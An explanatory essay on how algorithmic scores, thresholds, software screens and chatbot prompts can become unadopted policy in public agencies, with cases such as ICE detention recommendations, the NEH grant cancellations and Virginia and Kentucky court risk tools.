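# When algorithmic outputs become policy: whether AI augments or displaces human judgement, and how a fairness certificate could tell

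## What it means for an algorithm's output to become policy

An algorithm is a sequence of instructions that turns an input into an output. Public bodies and companies use algorithms to help decide who receives a benefit, which tax returns an inspector examines or which applicants get a loan. The output for a case may be a score, a label, a ranking, a recommendation or a piece of text. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) covers both tools that learn patterns from past records and tools that follow explicitly programmed rules, so long as they inform or execute a government's actions. By that definition, both a large statistical model and a few lines of code that compare an income with a limit can qualify.

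Most such outputs begin by helping a person decide. Some become de facto policy: they end up settling cases as a rule would, although no authorised person or body deliberated on the rule and adopted it. The idea of de facto policy is decades older than machine learning in government and comes largely from administrative law and the study of welfare offices.

### From a claim to a signature

Suppose a warehouse worker with a back injury applies for a sickness benefit. He fills in an online form, and the agency adds his earnings, earlier claims and a doctor's certificate from its records. A program converts these data into a score from 0 to 100, which is meant to express how likely he is to pass the medical test for the benefit. He scores 54. The agency, or the company that sold it the program, has set a threshold of 60, and the program recommends refusing applicants who score below it. If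 the threshold were 50, the program would recommend awarding him the benefit, even though his injury and his file would be the same. An official opens the case, sees the recommendation and signs the refusal.

Her signature makes the decision the agency's own, but how much of her judgement goes into it varies. She has discretion if the law or her employer lets her choose between permissible outcomes. If she departs from the recommendation, that is an override. She may also sign a refusal that the doctor's certificate clearly contradicts. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other available evidence. If the outcome would have been the same whatever she thought, the system has displaced her judgement, even though she signed the decision.

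The UK's Department for Work and Pensions describes a similar sequence for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their work. According to Computer Weekly, a medical matching tool first suggests a profile for the claim, and an agent then reviews the case and decides on the award. If agents simply accept the suggestion, the formal steps stay the same, but the department concedes in its own risk assessment that the agent's decision could become less meaningful.

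### Three conditions for de facto policy

An output amounts to de facto policy when all of the following hold:

- It applies across cases. Every claimant in the same position meets the same score, cut-off or list of options, so the effect is a regularity and not one odd decision.
- It settles outcomes in practice. Officials may have the power to decide otherwise, but the result almost never turns on their view.
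- No authorised body deliberated on it and adopted it. Nobody with the power to make such a rule, whether a legislature, a minister or a company's board, weighed it and chose it.

American courts look for something similar when they ask whether an agency has made a rule. Agencies must usually give the public notice and a chance to comment before they adopt a rule with binding effect. In the opinion article *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, Talbert (2026) points out that courts treat binding practical effect as central, and that an agency can bind its officials without issuing an explicit command. His main example is the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, which disability examiners for the US Social Security Administration must use. It takes them through a five-step evaluation screen by screen and generates the written explanation that judges later review. In one release, the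 agency changed the software so that examiners could no longer base a determination on a particular medical-vocational rule, without amending the regulation itself.

The example is weaker than Talbert's argument requires. By his own account, the change stopped examiners from using that rule inadvertently, and software that blocks a mistake may only enforce the existing regulation. He concedes that a stronger example is a risk tool from which the immigration agency ICE removed the option to recommend release. He would also require formal rulemaking only for mandatory tools that limit legally permissible reasoning and carry that limit into the official record. De facto policy is a broader category because it can exist where no law requires public consultation.

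When a speed camera enforces a published limit, its output does not become policy in this sense. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe the system that the Netherlands introduced in 1990. A camera photographs the licence plate, police staff feed the data into a network, and a central collection agency's computers turn the files into fines without human intervention. Driving 15 kilometres an hour too fast carries a fixed fine regardless of the circumstances. The system applies to every driver and settles nearly every case, but public law sets the limit and the fine. The system can still be harsh, but the harshness comes from a policy that somebody made. Before 1990, the public prosecutor might have reduced the fine for a driver who showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. The new law no longer allowed this.

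A housing office might score applicants for urgency, with staff departing from the ranking in four cases out of ten after a phone call or a visit. The formula covers every applicant, and perhaps nobody ever approved it, but it does not settle outcomes because staff treat it as one piece of evidence. The office-wide override rate can hide differences between branches, though. If one branch overrides the ranking constantly and another never does, the ranking may be de facto policy for applicants at the second branch.

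A score that almost always determines the decision is harder to classify. Officials may sign 98 recommendations in 100 because 98 are correct, and the acceptance rate alone does not show whether an official checked and agreed or would have signed anything. To find out, one has to know what would have happened if the official had disagreed. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question about when advice has already become the decision, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

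The Dutch student grants office came close to a pure case of de facto policy. Bovens and Zouridis report that by the early 1980s its officials were formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice pressed a button to accept the computer's decisions. Whether this was fully de facto policy depends on who had approved the standards in the program, and the answer is probably mixed, since the regulations were tightening over the same years. In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in great detail. A given student's grant may have come out much the same before and after the Act, but a body with authority had now chosen the method.

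### Case judgement and policy judgement

Two separate kinds of human judgement can disappear when an algorithm's output settles cases. Case judgement is a person's assessment of what should happen in one case, for instance whether this man with this injury can lift boxes for a living. Policy judgement is the choice of the goal, criterion and cut-off for all cases, which means deciding what the benefit is for, which evidence counts and how much is enough to qualify.

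Policy judgement is easy to overlook when it takes the form of a technical choice. Santa Clara County in California developed a tool that uses data from seven county agencies to predict which homeless people will cost public services most over the next year, so that it can prioritise them for permanent housing. Levy and colleagues accept that this may be justifiable, since people with high costs may also have high needs, and savings may free money for others. But it could also give lower priority to young people, who cost little now and may suffer more over the long term. If nobody decides whether to prioritise people by cost before the developers build the model, the developers make that decision when they choose what to predict.

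A legislature can openly adopt an automated rule, as the Dutch did with speeding fines. No official then asks why a driver was speeding, so case judgement is gone. Policy judgement remains, because elected representatives chose the rule and can change it.

A vendor's default can remove both. Suppose the company behind the benefit score ships it with the threshold at 60 because that suited an earlier customer, and the agency installs it without questioning the number. If officials then approve whatever result it gives, nobody has assessed the warehouse worker's back and nobody at the agency has chosen the threshold. Someone at the vendor picked it, but for another purpose and with no authority over the benefit. Levy and colleagues, drawing on work by Mulligan and Bamberger, trace this danger to the way governments buy software. Procurement is often exempt from the record-keeping and public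 involvement required for policy decisions, because managers see a purchase as a new way to perform a function they already consider well defined. The analysts who build the tool may not think it is their job to question that definition.

People also blame algorithms for policy judgements that they made themselves. When the vaccine allocation system at Stanford Medical Center put high-level administrators ahead of frontline workers during the Covid-19 pandemic, staff blamed a "very complex algorithm". The algorithm had applied the rules that decision-makers gave it. If those decision-makers had the authority to set the rules, the unpopular result was not de facto policy in the sense used here.

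### History of the idea

Officials made policy without debate long before they had computers. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits and sanctions. Their caseloads are too large for individual attention, so they invent routines for sorting people into types and rationing their own time. Together, these routines become what the agency does. Lipsky concluded that these workers, like legislators, make public policy, and that they make it "in the crowded offices and daily encounters" of their jobs.

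Many of the routines Lipsky described would meet the three conditions above. Welfare offices whose everyday procedures keep eligible people from applying have a policy that no legislature passed. Any comparison between an algorithm and the office it replaces therefore has to include the office's unwritten rules. Lipsky thought that society was not prepared to abandon decisions about people to machines. He published this at about the time when the Dutch grant officials' role was being reduced to pressing a button.

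Bovens and Zouridis traced how that happened. In the older grants office, officials knew their students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing. The officials could also be arbitrary. A department head who saw a student arrive by car decided he could pay for his own education, and a girl might receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the step before it. A template for the decision letter required fixed categories, the categories required a standard assessment, and the assessment determined which facts the office collected.

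The result was what Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials work through a program that leaves them little discretion. After 1986 clerks typed in the forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. From about 1996 the office moved towards a system-level bureaucracy, in which no employee handles routine cases and the staff design, link and maintain the systems. Discretion had passed to the designers, who were the new policy makers because they decided how to define a vague term or which databases to connect. They could also get the law wrong. An administrative court rejected the reading of the travel-expenses rules that they had built into the student finance system.

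Bovens and Zouridis saw gains in this as well as losses, since a computer does not look out of the window to see whether a student has come by car. They cite Groothuis and Svensson's finding that the legal quality of decisions rises strongly when expert systems support them fully, and that most errors arose where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. On that evidence, the middle stage, in which a person approves what a program proposes, may be the worst of the three. Their account covers large agencies that process thousands of standard cases under a legal framework, and they left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. Zouridis and his co-authors later named tax departments, social security agencies and collectors of traffic fines as the typical examples. Dutch politicians had approved the changes in regulations and the investments in technology,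 but there was never an explicit debate about the transformation.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American legal scholar Citron made the concern a legal one by arguing that automated systems combine two functions that US administrative law separates, and observe the safeguards of neither. The first is adjudication, in which an agency acts on a person individually and owes that person notice and a hearing. The second is rulemaking, in which an agency affects the rights and duties of many people and owes the public a chance to take part. These roughly match case judgement and policy judgement. Programmers alter a policy when they translate it into code, often without meaning to. For example, US food stamp law limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of help, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month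 limit and leave out the exceptions.

Her main evidence came from Colorado's public benefits system. State programmers encoded the policy, and a private vendor, EDS, built the engine that applied it. Between September 2004 and April 2007, more than nine hundred incorrect rules entered the system. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. Eligibility workers reviewed and finalised the system's results, but it still produced hundreds of thousands of wrong eligibility decisions and benefit calculations, so a worker's agreement with the system in these cases did not show that the system was right.

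Citron inferred that systems with a human reviewer differ little in practice from fully automated ones, because automation bias leads reviewers to trust a suggested answer as a final decision. But in her own material, some Colorado workers noticed the system's errors and entered fictitious data to get round them; officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. These workers lacked an ordinary way to correct the system, which calls for a different remedy than excessive trust does. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) argued more broadly that agencies owe their existence to expertise and nimbleness, so an agency that automates these away undermines the case for having it. They still wanted agencies to adopt technology, but only where it strengthens those qualities.

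Three questions follow. How does an algorithm's output come to decide cases when nobody adopted it as a rule, and what stops officials from departing from it? What would it mean for a system to strengthen people's judgement instead of replacing it, and how can a court or a researcher tell which has happened? Could an assessor test for that difference when issuing a fairness certificate, a document stating that a system met specified fairness criteria at a specified time?

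## How the design of a tool sets policy

The designers of the benefit tool decided much of the warehouse worker's case before he applied. They chose what the score would predict, where to set the threshold, which recommendations the program could make and in what order an official would see the evidence. Each choice applies to every claimant, as a clause in a regulation would. The official who opens his file sees only the result and may not know that the designers had other options.

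### What the system predicts

A developer would usually estimate a claimant's chance of passing the medical test from earlier claims, so the model would learn from the decisions of past assessors. If those assessors were strict about back injuries, the model would give claimants with back injuries lower scores. The developer could instead predict how likely a claimant is to be out of work a year later. Two men with the same injury would then get different scores if one of them lived in a town with more jobs, and the incapacity benefit would partly become an unemployment benefit. Testing both models for accuracy would not settle which to use, because they predict different things.

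In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) list design decisions that embed policy, including the prediction target, what the system optimises, the type of model, the data it learns from and how staff interact with it. They add that a machine-learning system can keep making policy after it is installed, as it adapts. An agency may therefore approve one policy and be running a different one two years later, even though nobody has edited the software.

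### What a threshold implies

Once a model produces a probability, someone has to choose how high it must be before the agency acts. The right threshold can be calculated from how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

Take a tax office that selects returns for inspection. A given return has a probability p of containing a serious error. If the office inspects a return that turns out to be correct, it has made a false flag, at a cost C_FP that includes the inspector's time and the taxpayer's trouble. If it leaves a faulty return alone, it has missed a case, at a cost C_FN. Inspecting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the return alone is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Inspecting is the cheaper course when

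(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose the office inspects every return with a risk above 0.2. The formula gives this cut-off when C_FN is four times C_FP, since 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so the office is treating a missed error as four times as bad as a needless inspection. With a cut-off of 0.5 it would treat them as equally bad, and with a cut-off of 0.1 it would treat a missed error as nine times as bad.

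If the office inspects 100 returns that each carry a risk of 0.3, it can expect about 70 needless inspections, and if it inspects none of them, it can expect to miss about 30 errors. When a miss counts four times as much as a needless inspection, the 30 misses count as 120 against 70, so the office should inspect. When the two mistakes count equally, it should leave the returns alone, even though the returns and the model are the same.

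The office may have picked 0.2 because it was the software's default, or because it flagged about as many returns as the inspectors could check. Either way, the office will trade one mistake for the other at a rate of four to one, even if nobody chose that ratio.

The same arithmetic applies to the benefit score, if a score of 54 means a 54% chance of passing the medical test. Here a false flag is an award to someone who would have failed, and a missed case is a refusal of someone who would have passed. Setting the threshold at 60 means counting a wrongful award as one and a half times as bad as a wrongful refusal, while setting it at 50 means counting them as equally bad. The warehouse worker, who scored 54, gets the benefit at a threshold of 50 but not at 60, so the outcome depends on how the two mistakes are weighed.

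The formula assumes that the probabilities are accurate, so that about 30 in 100 returns with a risk of 0.3 contain an error. It also assumes that only mistakes do harm, and that the same mistake harms everyone equally. The last assumption is false in a benefits office, where a wrongful refusal does more harm to a claimant without savings than to one with a working spouse. Using a single cut-off despite this difference is itself a policy, and an official with discretion might have softened it.

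### Removing a recommendation

Designers also decide which answers a tool can give. A rare measurement of how much this matters comes from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains people who may face deportation. Its officers decide whether to detain or release each person, considering flight risk and danger, as judges do when setting bail in criminal cases. Since 2012 the officers have used a program, the Risk Classification Assessment, that recommends whom to detain.

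Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, were the first researchers to obtain the program's algorithm and publish its method. They concluded that political preferences drove the recommendations that ICE presented as findings about risk. They also argued that changes to the program had produced automated recommendations to detain hundreds of thousands of people in violation of the US Constitution. This is their own legal argument, but a later study measured the effect of one of the changes.

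Until 5 June 2017, the program could recommend release, detention or referral to a supervisor. That day, ICE removed the release option and cut referrals by two-thirds, so the program now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect with a regression discontinuity in time, which compares outcomes just before and just after a date. The people ICE arrested in early June were probably much like those it had arrested in late May, so a sudden change in outcomes at that date points to the new software. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%.

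Before the change, officers overrode the program's release recommendations well over half the time and detained the person anyway, but they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Someone recommended for release therefore had a better chance of going free than someone recommended for detention, which helps to explain how removing release recommendations could halve the number of releases even though officers rejected most of them.

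After the change, the program recommended detention far more widely, but officers overrode that advice only slightly more often. Hausman found that supervisors became more likely to overrule an officer who had ordered a release, which worked against even this small increase.

Judges in criminal courts override advice to detain far more often than ICE officers do. Hausman cites research in which judges overrode more than half of recommendations to detain a defendant and 12% of recommendations to release one. In a study by Stevenson and Doleac, judges rejected 57% of recommendations to divert offenders and 27% of recommendations against diversion. Hausman knew of no setting besides ICE in which decision-makers almost never departed from advice to detain, and he suspects that ICE officers' lack of independence is part of the reason. His figure of one half may therefore be too high for a court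 or an agency whose staff have more independence, although he notes that Albright also found large effects when recommendations changed in criminal bail cases.

Hausman could not separate the effect of the changed recommendations from that of the program's flight-risk scores, which ICE also altered. His data contained no demographic information, so he could not tell whether the change affected some nationalities or races more than others. With this kind of method, the estimated effect of the software also includes the effect of anything else that changed abruptly on the same date, such as an unrecorded instruction to officers. A fall in releases also does not show how many of the newly detained people would have fled or harmed someone.

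ICE made this change to its software deliberately, to carry out what Hausman describes as a policy decision to detain more people. If ICE's managers had the authority to make that decision, it was an adopted policy that the public could not easily see, rather than de facto policy in the strict sense. The distinction affects the remedy, because an agency can correct an unexamined default by examining it but needs to publish a hidden decision. Hausman suggests that agencies should be as open about policy changes they make through algorithms as about any others.

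### The order of the screens

ICE removed a possible outcome. Software can also leave every outcome available but restrict the reasons an official can give for reaching it. The US disability software, the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), does this through its screens. Talbert points out that they determine the order in which examiners consider the evidence, the options they see at each stage and the form in which they explain their reasoning. The software then uses their answers to generate the Disability Determination Explanation, which becomes the agency's official account of the decision.

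The Social Security Administration blocked Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 in version 9.0 of the software. Such rules combine a claimant's remaining capacity for work with age, education and experience.

When an explanation from eCAT does not mention a line of reasoning, a judge reading it on appeal cannot tell whether the examiner considered and rejected that reasoning or never had the option. The claimant cannot challenge the omission either, because no one asked the examiner to justify it.

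An agency could reply that a fixed order of screens is only procedural, and federal law exempts rules of agency organisation and procedure from public consultation. A checklist that takes every examiner through the same steps may also protect claimants from careless work. Talbert accepts that organising a workflow is procedural, but he argues that a constraint is more than procedural when the examiner cannot adjust it to the facts of a case. He wants agencies to disclose which answers open or close later screens, and to consider public consultation when a change substantially alters the available reasoning or the outcomes. He would exempt threshold adjustments that do not materially affect outcomes, but few would qualify, since people usually move a threshold to change what happens to the cases near it.

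Talbert gives no figure for how many disability claims came out differently because of eCAT. His argument shows how software can keep reasoning out of the record, but as evidence that the software changes who gets a benefit, it is much weaker than Hausman's study.

### The wording of a prompt

An official with a chatbot can apply a criterion to a thousand cases by typing one question. In the spring of 2025 an official did this with grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. The grantees and several scholarly associations sued. The federal judge's ruling of 7 May 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), reconstructs the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

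In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection with DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the President had created by executive order. Neither had experience in government or awarding grants. Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated not applicable.

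Fox took the short project descriptions from the staff's spreadsheet and gave them to ChatGPT with a standard question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The chatbot had to start its answer with yes or no and add a reason, all within 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

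This prompt contained several of the design choices described above. The words "at all" set a threshold close to zero, because most research on history or culture has some connection with identity or inclusion. Under the cost formula, such a threshold treats keeping one DEI grant as far worse than losing many unrelated ones. The chatbot had to answer yes or no, so it could not report that a description was too short to judge. Fox also decided what evidence the chatbot saw by supplying a summary instead of the application. He did not define the central term, DEI, so its meaning depended on whatever associations the model had learned.

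ChatGPT answered yes for a scholarly edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome, repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and a whaling museum's new pavilion with a whale skeleton. In its description, the museum had promised visitors an "inclusive" experience. McMahon thought it would hardly be surprising if the chatbot had inferred that its users wanted reasons to cancel grants and had supplied them. She offered no test of this, and the breadth of the question alone could explain such answers.

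By McMahon's count, the officials listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. They cancelled 1,057 grants because this process had marked them as related to DEI. The grants they ended were worth more than $100 million in all.

These totals make it harder to say how much ChatGPT changed. The officials were also suspicious of any grant from the previous administration, and Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, testified that the aim was a "clean slate". They cancelled all but 40 of about 1,500 grants, so they did not need much help choosing which to cancel. For many projects, the chatbot may have supplied a reason for a cancellation that would have happened anyway. But Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of those to keep, so a "yes" from ChatGPT was enough to cancel a grant.

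The law gives the NEH's chairperson authority over its grants, acting with the advice of a council. Nobody told McDonald that a chatbot had written the reasons on the spreadsheet. He noticed that some of them identified no connection with DEI and asked Fox to let those projects continue, but added that it was Fox's decision. Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and DOGE sent the cancellation letters in McDonald's name. Fox and Cavanaugh, using ChatGPT, had displaced his judgement.

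The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name one grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's answer. The government also argued that McDonald had made the final decision, that it had no duty to subsidise every kind of speech, and that disputes over grants belonged in a court for contract claims.

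McMahon ruled against the government on each point. She held that DOGE had acted without legal authority and that the cancellations violated the First Amendment by penalising disfavoured viewpoints and grants associated with the previous administration. She also held that they violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, relying partly on Fox's keyword searches of the grant descriptions for terms such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay". According to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026), she permanently blocked the government from enforcing the cancellations. The government had a right to appeal, and as a trial court's ruling, the decision does not bind other courts.

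The ruling does not settle whether an agency official with proper authority and a lawful criterion may make policy with a prompt. McMahon did not rule on the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires US agencies to give reasons for their decisions and to consult the public on many rules.

Without a lawsuit, a historian of Rome would have had little chance of learning that her grant had ended after ChatGPT answered a question about DEI. The cancellation letters cited the agency's priorities and the President's agenda but gave no reason specific to the project. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision, and none of them mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT. After the court ordered it to supplement the record, it produced about 3,700 more, which revealed both.

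### Buying a tool, and the policy inside it

At ICE and the NEH, government employees made the decisive choices themselves. When an agency buys a finished system, the vendor has usually made many of those choices already. According to Mulligan and Bamberger, agencies mostly have no say in, and often do not know, how a product models what it predicts, what data it was trained on, how it handles uncertainty, whether it is tuned toward false positives or false negatives, and where its confidence thresholds are set. In the formula's terms, the vendor has chosen a ratio between C_FP and C_FN, and the agency applies that ratio in its decisions.

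The main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that Wisconsin used in sentencing to estimate an offender's risk of reoffending. A defendant named Loomis challenged its use, partly over how it might take gender into account. The state replied that COMPAS gave men and women the same assessment but compared each offender with a reference group of the same gender. If so, a man and a woman who gave identical answers could receive different scores. Wisconsin's highest court does not allow judges to use gender in sentencing, but the courts that heard the case could not establish how COMPAS used it.

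In 2017 the US Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court, conceded that the use of gender raised "a serious constitutional question". He still advised the Court not to hear the case, because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. The state's failure to find this out thus became a reason not to review its use of the tool. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin had ever deliberated on the question of gender, and concluded that the state had left the matter to the vendor.

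They also cite a study by Brauneis and Goodman, who used public-records laws to ask 42 agencies in 23 US states about six algorithmic programs. Only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania supplied its algorithm and substantial details of its development. Most of the public bodies did not even have a record of the problem the model was meant to solve, or of how they would measure its success. Most of the courts that Brauneis and Goodman approached claimed to be exempt from such requests, which explains some of the missing information. The stronger evidence is that many agencies' own documents showed they had no access to the algorithm or its design.

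Procurement law does little to expose these choices. It promotes low prices, fair bidding, innovation and competition, and in general only a losing bidder can challenge a contract, so a claimant harmed by the threshold cannot. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to give reasons, consult experts and allow public scrutiny when a design choice limits their later discretion or involves choosing between values. They also propose "contestable design", meaning systems that display the settings that encode these choices and let people revisit them.

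The ICE case suggests that control over the software is not enough, because an agency can change its own program without telling the public. A requirement to give reasons would apply both to systems an agency buys and to those it builds. Under that requirement, someone with authority in the benefits office would have to explain, before the first claimant received a score, why a wrongful award is one and a half times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

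## Why officials follow or reject a tool's recommendations

When the official opens the warehouse worker's file, she sees a score of 54 and a recommendation to refuse him. To override it, she has to look at the evidence, form her own view, notice that it differs from the recommendation and decide that the difference is worth acting on. She may accept the recommendation for different reasons, and the agency's records would look the same in each case. She may skip the doctor's certificate because forty other files are waiting, or read it and assume that the program is more reliable than she is. She may also be certain that the program is wrong and sign anyway, because people would blame her for a mistaken award but not for a refusal that the program had recommended.

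### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can lead an official to accept a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a paper on decisions made with erroneous algorithmic scores, contrasts this with algorithm aversion, in which people prefer human judgement even when they have clear evidence that the algorithm predicts better. Which of the two is more likely depends on the type of task and how much of it the machine performs.

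An official can also follow a tool without trusting it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) mentions officials who approve a prepared decision because they lack the time, context or skills to assess the case, and others who follow the tool to reduce their responsibility. People sometimes call all of this automation bias, but the remedies differ. Showing an official how often the tool is wrong may help if she trusts it too much, but not if she already knows it is wrong and is afraid to say so.

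Many governments rely on officials to catch a tool's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. He concluded that the vast majority of research shows people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. In his view, the policies make faulty tools look safe and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff. He would require agencies to show evidence that their reviewers can oversee a tool before adopting it.

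Studies of real courts and agencies show more mixed results than Green's conclusion suggests. Officials there often reject a tool's advice, sometimes for good reasons.

### Time and paperwork

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely too much on a machine's advice. An agency adds pressure to follow the advice if it asks officials for an explanation only when they disagree. ICE did this with its detention program, where officers who objected to a recommendation had to enter their reasons on the screen (Koulish and Calvo, 2019, *The Human Factor*).

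Paperwork can favour one answer, as it did in Virginia's courts. In 2002 the state introduced a risk score that predicted whether people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences would be convicted of another felony within three years. The legislature wanted to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison to make room for violent offenders with longer sentences, so the state's sentencing commission set the threshold to pick out the 25% with the lowest scores. If a defendant scored below the threshold, the judge's cover sheet had a ticked box recommending an alternative punishment.

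*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares defendants just below the risk threshold, who were recommended for diversion, with defendants just above it, who had nearly the same risk but no recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore affected sentencing, but fewer than half of the defendants recommended for diversion received it.

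A Virginia judge who sentenced outside the state's guidelines had to give written reasons. For low-risk defendants, the tool added diversion to the sentences that complied with the guidelines, but the usual jail or prison terms still complied. A judge could reject a recommendation to divert without writing anything, but might have to give written reasons for diverting someone the tool had not recommended. This may be one reason so many defendants recommended for diversion did not receive it.

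Most of these sentences followed guilty pleas, which prosecutors had often negotiated. Stevenson and Doleac attribute the decisions to judges for brevity but accept that prosecutors played a large part.

### Who gets the blame

A judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble, because that defendant never had the chance to show it. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that lenders face the same imbalance, since a bank never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. Officials therefore have a personal reason to be harsh, whatever threshold the agency has chosen. A tool's recommendation may change this by giving them something else to blame.

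Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tested this idea on bail decisions in Kentucky. Within 24 hours of an arrest, a court employee telephoned a judge, described the case and the defendant, and got a decision in a few minutes. The employee could also tell the judge the defendant's risk level, which came from a twelve-question checklist. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. For example, a defendant scored 13, or moderate risk, if he had another case pending (7 points), an earlier failure to appear in court (2), earlier misdemeanour convictions (2) and a history of drug or alcohol abuse (2). If he also had no verified means of support, he scored 14 and was high risk. Judges heard only the risk level.

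In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the checklist stayed the same. The recommendation to release covered about 90% of defendants, although judges had previously released only 32% without money bail. Judges could override it by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

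To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright measured how the gap between defendants who scored 13 and those who scored 14 changed after the June 2011 law. The gap alone could also reflect the risk labels, because judges heard "moderate" for a 13 and "high" for a 14, but they had heard those labels before the law too. The data covered about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013. Release without money bail rose by around 40% for defendants just below the cut-off.

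The law had also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase could have come from judges hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases, and concluded that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions near the cut-off by 30–40%. Another check looked only at people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them too, although any judge could see that they were low-risk.

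If the recommendation told judges nothing new about the defendant, it must have changed something else. Albright's explanation is that it made release less risky for the judge. Let P_D be the probability that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and C_D the criticism that the judge expects for detaining him. Let P_M be the probability that he absconds or reoffends if released without money bail, and C_M the criticism the judge would then face. The judge sets money bail when

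P_D × C_D < P_M × C_M.

Suppose that P_D is 0.5, P_M is 0.2, C_D is 1 and C_M is 4. The judge's expected cost is then 0.5 for setting bail and 0.8 for release, so the judge sets bail. If the judge can point to the legislature's recommendation after a bad outcome, C_M may fall to 2. The expected cost of release is then 0.4, so the judge releases the defendant, even though the defendant's risk has not changed. The calculation resembles the one for an agency's threshold, but here the costs fall on the judge. Even if an agency carefully weighs harm to the public when it sets a threshold, its officials can decide differently because they are weighing harm to themselves.

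Albright's data record what judges did, not why. A judge who thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy, and never worried about blame, would also have released more people. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of judicial elections, offers more direct evidence that blame matters. Just before the vote, judges running for re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Respect for the algorithm would not explain this temporary increase.

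In Virginia the same motive may have reduced sentences. The state had a separate risk score for sex offenders, which judges could use only to justify longer sentences than the guidelines otherwise allowed. Average sentences nevertheless fell after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges a "political shield" when they wanted to be lenient, but they had relatively few such cases to study.

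Scrutiny can make people more or less likely to follow a machine's recommendation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. The effect may depend on what people have to answer for. Those who must explain their reasoning have a motive to check the recommendation, but if they will be judged on a single bad outcome, they have a motive to follow it so they can blame the machine.

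### Following the advice that fits

People also accept advice that agrees with what they already think and reject advice that does not, a pattern researchers call selective adherence. The ICE officers who overrode most recommendations to release but almost none to detain behaved this way.

The Virginia judges did something similar with young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have long been more lenient with them because they consider them less culpable. After the state adopted the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

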